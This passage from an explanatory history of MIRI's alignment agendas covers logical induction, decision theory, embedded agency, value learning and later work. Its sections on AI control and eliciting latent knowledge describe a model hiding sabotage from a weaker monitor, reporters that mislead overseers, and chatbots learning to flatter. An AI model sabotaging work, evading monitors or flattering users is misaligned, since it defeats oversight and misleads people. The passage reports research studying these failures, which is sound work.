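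Deep learning also weakened Karnofsky's case for tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, might make an agent easier to build than a tool, and it was very hard to see how a trained network reached its answers. He still saw some potential in tools but was less confident that they would be feasible. He had moved much closer to the institute's view of the danger, but his organisation remained unconvinced by its research.

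### An agenda for machine learning

By then the institute had already started to address the charge of irrelevance. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, about systems descended from the machine learning of the time, and MIRI (2016) reported that half of its research team had begun to work on it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight topics:

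- **Inductive ambiguity identification:** how a system can notice that its training examples don't settle a new case, and ask.
- **Robust human imitation:** how to train a system to imitate people doing complex tasks.
- **Informed oversight:** how to get a system to help an overseer judge its work.
- **Generalizable environmental goals:** how to give a system goals about the world instead of its sensor data.
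- **Conservative concepts:** how a system can learn a concept that leaves out strange borderline cases.
- **Impact measures:** how to discourage side effects.
- **Mild optimization:** how to make a system stop when it has done a job well enough.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** how to remove a system's reasons to deceive people or compete with them for resources.

Several of these problems came from the 2014 agenda's sections on values and error tolerance. Reliable agent design, the largest part of that agenda, is missing from the list. Taylor and colleagues still considered it valuable but treated it as a separate programme.

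They illustrated the first topic with a well-known parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that both "Soviet" and "sunny" fit its examples, then ask someone to label a picture of an American tank in sunshine. Programmers already had methods for choosing such questions, but these assumed either that new cases would resemble the training data or that the possible rules were simple, and neither assumption holds if the Soviets start disguising their tanks.

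Jessica Taylor proposed a form of mild optimization called a "quantilizer", which picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the available plans. Suppose a program can choose among 1,000 plans of the kind people would normally consider, and the one with the highest score is a disaster. A program that maximises the score picks the disaster every time, while a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. If q is the fraction it picks from, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random choice among all the plans. The method limits the harm only if ordinary plans are usually safe, and a 1% risk is still far too high for a system that makes thousands of such choices.

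These topics are more relevant than those on the earlier list because they concern a kind of system that existed. Researchers could train a small network and see whether it produced a query about the tank. Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Steinhardt and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the same year. It overlapped with the agenda but was closer to everyday machine-learning research. The institute did little work on its second agenda after 2017, but other groups continued to study most of the topics.

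### Logical induction

The confidential fifth result was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues published in September 2016. MIRI presented it as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to conjectures before anyone can prove or disprove them.

It grew out of two of the other papers in the review. Soares explained that the method in one paper respected logical relations, so two claims known to be mutually exclusive never had probabilities totaling more than 1. The method in the other learned from patterns, so after seeing many digits of π it gave a distant digit the same chance of being a 5 as a 3. Neither paper impressed the reviewers much, and Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. The simplest ways of getting the two properties conflicted, and trying to combine the properties led to the new result.

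Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 means a probability of 30%. Every day a theorem-prover adds to the list of proven statements and the market sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that none of these traders can exploit.

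For example, suppose each day the market prices the statement that a new digit of π, too far out to calculate that day, is a 7. If the price stays at $0.20, a trader can sell a share each time. It receives $0.20 and has to pay $1 about one time in ten, so it gains $0.10 per share on average. If it keeps its unsettled bets small, its losses stay limited while its winnings keep growing. The market must therefore bring the price close to $0.10, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

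The researchers also gave an algorithm for setting the prices. With only one statement, if the traders taken together want to buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a buyer can't gain anything. If they want to sell at every price, it sets the price at $0. Otherwise there is a price in between where they want to do neither, provided that their orders change smoothly as the price changes. For many statements, the algorithm uses a fixed-point argument similar to the one in the workshop result about truth. The algorithm limits the traders' total gain to at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so they can never make more than $1.

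This was a major advance on logical uncertainty. It gave researchers a clear definition of satisfactory probabilities, which the 2014 agenda had lacked, and a proof that a program could meet it. However, the definition concerns only the long run. You could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and the market would still satisfy it. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, though Soares had defended such results because earlier ideal methods of prediction couldn't run at all. The problem is therefore partly solved, but there is still no good account of what a reasoner should believe when it has limited time, such as one second to bet on a digit.

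### The second grant and Dewey's doubts

Logical induction also improved the institute's standing with its largest critic among funders. Open Philanthropy (2017) granted the institute $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about the institute's work. It had also made more grants on AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement.

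Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical. One enthusiastic review from a well-qualified reviewer is little evidence that the whole programme was on the right track, but it is stronger evidence for Open Philanthropy's more modest claim that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey gave his own reasons for doubt. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory of reliable agents would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he took other research into account.

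Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, but he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI's reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real system. AIXI was the closest example, and he could say only that two accomplished researchers had found it inspiring. He also noted that AI researchers had taken up the institute's ideas about learning values and accepting correction but had shown little interest in reliable agent design. This made it harder to blame the lack of interest on the institute's style or its position outside academia.

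He saw more promise in training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. Christiano argued that such an AI wouldn't need a perfect model of human values. Even with a vague one, it would know that people don't want it to kill them. He also argued that an AI that was roughly right would ask questions and avoid manipulating anyone, which would gradually correct its mistakes. That correction isn't guaranteed, as the example of the drink-serving robot that asked leading questions shows.

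In his reply, Soares compared early design mistakes to a small choice made in the 1970s by the designers of the programming language C. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which has caused security holes ever since. He also said that not every mistake would be fatal, because a serious flaw would most likely produce an AI that didn't work or was obviously misaligned. He wanted the theory because it would help with many kinds of failure at once, and he did not try to match each problem to a particular disaster.

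Sotala thought Dewey was asking for too much by seeking complete descriptions. Programmers whose software runs several processes at once use a special logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a file will eventually get it". The logic doesn't cover screen design or memory use, but it helps them avoid a common type of error. A theory of agents might be useful in the same limited way.

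Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better partly because fewer people had criticised it, and pointed out that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured it. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already writing code for them. He added that the institute's approach would run into many of the same difficulties and that a logical inductor, for example, may also fail in new situations, so people would need to make it reliable as they would a neural network.

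Dewey did not conclude that the work should stop. He thought the institute was about the right size to find out whether he was wrong. Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, called the research one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety and distinguished four arguments for it that partly conflict. One argument requires only that researchers become less confused about reasoning, while another requires a theory precise enough to build an AI from. Logical induction meets the first standard but is far from meeting the second.

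### Trust in successors

Logical induction also helped with self-trust. In the long run, if a logical inductor conditions on the fact that it will assign a statement a probability above 80% next year, it assigns that statement a probability of at least roughly 80% now. It treats its future probabilities as better informed than its current ones. It doesn't have to prove its own consistency to do this, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle.

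But a logical inductor only has beliefs, and the agent that ran the nuclear reactor needed to know what its successor would do. A successor with excellent beliefs about the control rods could still have a different goal, or a decision rule that uses those beliefs badly. In 2025, *Understanding Trust* still only sketched basic results about agents with goals. The original problem, for agents that act only on proof, has constructions but no attractive solution. Most researchers have moved on to probabilistic versions, which are partly solved for beliefs and open for actions.

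### Decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed timeless decision theory into functional decision theory, which they published in 2017. Soares had described the aim as a simple rule that does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in "medical" versions of the problem. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what is likely given that one does it.

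In one medical version, a gene causes both a disease and a taste for a harmless chewing gum. Of the people who chew the gum, 90% get the disease, compared with 10% of those who don't. The gum is worth 1 point and the disease −100. Evidential decision theory gives chewing a value of 1 − 90 = −89 and not chewing −10, so it recommends giving up the gum. But giving it up doesn't change your genes, and whichever genes you have, you are 1 point better off if you chew.

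Functional decision theory uses a diagram of what depends on what, in which the agent's decision procedure is a separate item. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure, so you take one box, as in timeless decision theory. In the chewing-gum problem, you chew the gum because the gene doesn't depend on the procedure.

The hard part is drawing the diagram. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may be no fact about which calculation a physical process is running. For instance, if one program prints 1 for "take one box" and another prints 0, it isn't obvious whether they are running the same calculation. This problem is close to the 2014 agenda's question about how one program's choice bears on another's, which has no generally accepted answer.

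Dewey was "pretty sure" that the institute had significantly advanced decision theory, mainly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had examined the work closely. He was puzzled that the work had so few supporters in the profession and thought the explanation was mostly social. The institute's theory handles the examples that motivated it well but is incomplete, and it has had little visible effect on how companies train AI systems.

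### Agents inside the world

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant combined naturalized induction with several other problems under the name "embedded agency". They started from the observation that a real agent is smaller than the world it has to think about and is made of the same material. The new name made it easier to see how the problems were connected, but didn't solve the problems.

Researchers have solved one part in theory. AIXI can't properly predict another AIXI, because its hypotheses are ordinary programs and AIXI isn't one. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano avoided this problem with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. It answers whether a program's probability of printing 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

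Randomness lets the oracle handle a program that asks whether it will itself print 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the program always prints 0, and if the oracle always says no, the program always prints 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the threshold at which the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that agents with such an oracle can take each other into account and learn to play well against each other. These agents still receive observations and choose actions through fixed channels, so they don't fully understand that an anvil could destroy them.

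The real world may also be too complicated to appear among an agent's hypotheses at all. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote one of the papers in the 2016 review, and Alexander Appel began publishing an approach to this called infra-Bayesianism. The agent works with a range of probabilities and picks the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. In the umbrella example, suppose you know only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 40%. Without an umbrella, your expected utility could be as low as 0.6 × 10 = 6. With one it is 8, so you carry it. The theory offers guarantees even when none of the agent's exact models is right, but it remains a specialised mathematical programme. Overall, researchers have recast the problem and partly solved it.

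### Goals in an unfamiliar model of the world

The problem of ontological shifts now appears as a question about neural networks. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, described a hypothetical AI that controls a vault containing a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the cameras. The AI's network may contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the task is to train the AI to report this.

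The obvious method is to ask the AI many questions whose answers people know and reward it for being right. This can produce an honest reporter, which translates what the network contains, or one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training doesn't distinguish between them. De Blanc's translation method had the same weakness when a sticker covered the cleaning robot's sensor.

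This version is a better research problem than the 2012 entry because it is about a type of system that people really build and it describes what a bad solution would look like. The center offered prizes for proposals and received many, but nobody has found a method that clearly works in the worst case.

### Learning values from people

Value learning has changed the most. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is taken to be

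P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If people choose A 73% of the time, A's score is about 1 point higher than B's. The robot then practises whatever gets a high score. Companies later used the same idea to train chatbots, and it became a standard part of making language models helpful.

In one sense, this achieves what Muehlhauser asked for in 2012, because it derives a kind of utility function from human choices on a large scale. It also allows for inconsistent people, since the formula gives each choice a probability and doesn't require every choice to fit the function. But the scores reflect what the raters like, and raters make mistakes. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and a chatbot trained on such ratings learns to flatter.

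In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified a deeper obstacle by proving that an AI can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. The moves fit both explanations, and preferring the simpler one doesn't help, because wanting to lose is about as simple a goal as wanting to win. The AI therefore needs some assumptions about how people fail, and nobody can derive those from behaviour alone either.

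Researchers have made much less progress on value extrapolation. By about 2016 the institute was moving away from an AI that carries out humanity's extrapolated will and towards one that performs limited tasks. This let people postpone the harder questions about values. Extrapolation has since been mostly abandoned as an engineering goal, although learning from human choices works well enough for commercial products.

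### Confinement

The 2014 agenda dropped Muehlhauser's entry on confining an AI, but the Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* has separate entries on containing an AI through its software, its hardware and its contact with people. The survey also lists tripwires, which Tallinn had wanted in 2011, and ways of detecting an intention to deceive.

Since late 2023 the subject has returned under the name "AI control". Researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, assumed that a capable language model might be trying to sabotage its users and asked how they could still get useful work from it. In their experiments, the model wrote programs and tried to hide flaws in them. A weaker model that they trusted rated how suspicious each program looked, and people inspected the most suspicious few. If people can check 20 of 1,000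 programs, random checks catch a single sabotaged program 2% of the time. Checking the 20 most suspicious programs catches it every time, provided the weaker model reliably ranks it among them.

This approach has a definite first step and a measurable result, because one team can play the saboteur while another defends. It doesn't require a theory of values or a transparent AI. But it depends on the weaker model recognising sabotage, which becomes doubtful as the difference in ability grows. Researchers now study confinement experimentally, but they haven't solved it.

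### The institute leaves technical research

In 2018 the institute announced new research into AI systems that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to ordinary deep learning. It kept most of the results private, so outsiders again could not judge them. In late 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus.

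In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had concluded that alignment research was going too slowly to prevent a catastrophe and that governments would have to stop the development of more powerful AI. Its theorists left later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A smaller technical team at the institute now studies how governments could verify an agreement to halt.

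The institute believed that people would build dangerous AI before anyone solved the listed problems. Fox and Sotala had warned of this in 2013. The institute didn't say that it had chosen the wrong problems.

### Measurable tasks in 2026

By 2026 AI safety researchers have plenty of tasks with scores. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow the written specifications for their behaviour. This is good evidence of progress on the behaviour people measure, but the essay also argues that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes, and that resistance to deliberate attacks remains unsolved. If a model's rate of serious mistakes falls from 1% to 0.1% while people let it make a hundred times as many important decisions, it will make ten times as many serious mistakes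 as before.

A score also covers only the failures that someone thought to test for. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed that Yudkowsky's imaginary AI was pursuing smiles rather than happiness. Someone still has to work out which situations would reveal this, and there is no score for that work.

Richard Ngo raises another difficulty in *What just happened?* (2026), arguing that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Training on human preferences, for example, made language models both better behaved and much more useful. Commenters in 2012 had worried that work on the institute's own problems would make AI more capable, but research on real systems has done so more, because theorems about ideal agents have rarely helped anyone build anything.

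Some researchers now try to estimate how much of the alignment work is finished. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the effort in person-years with that of earlier engineering projects, and guesses that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme. It puts progress at about 10–20%, partly because some older worries don't apply to language models. Checking such a figure would require a rough list of the remaining tasks. Multifoliaterose asked for that list in 2010, and nobody has a complete one for the parts of the problem that concern systems much more capable than their makers.
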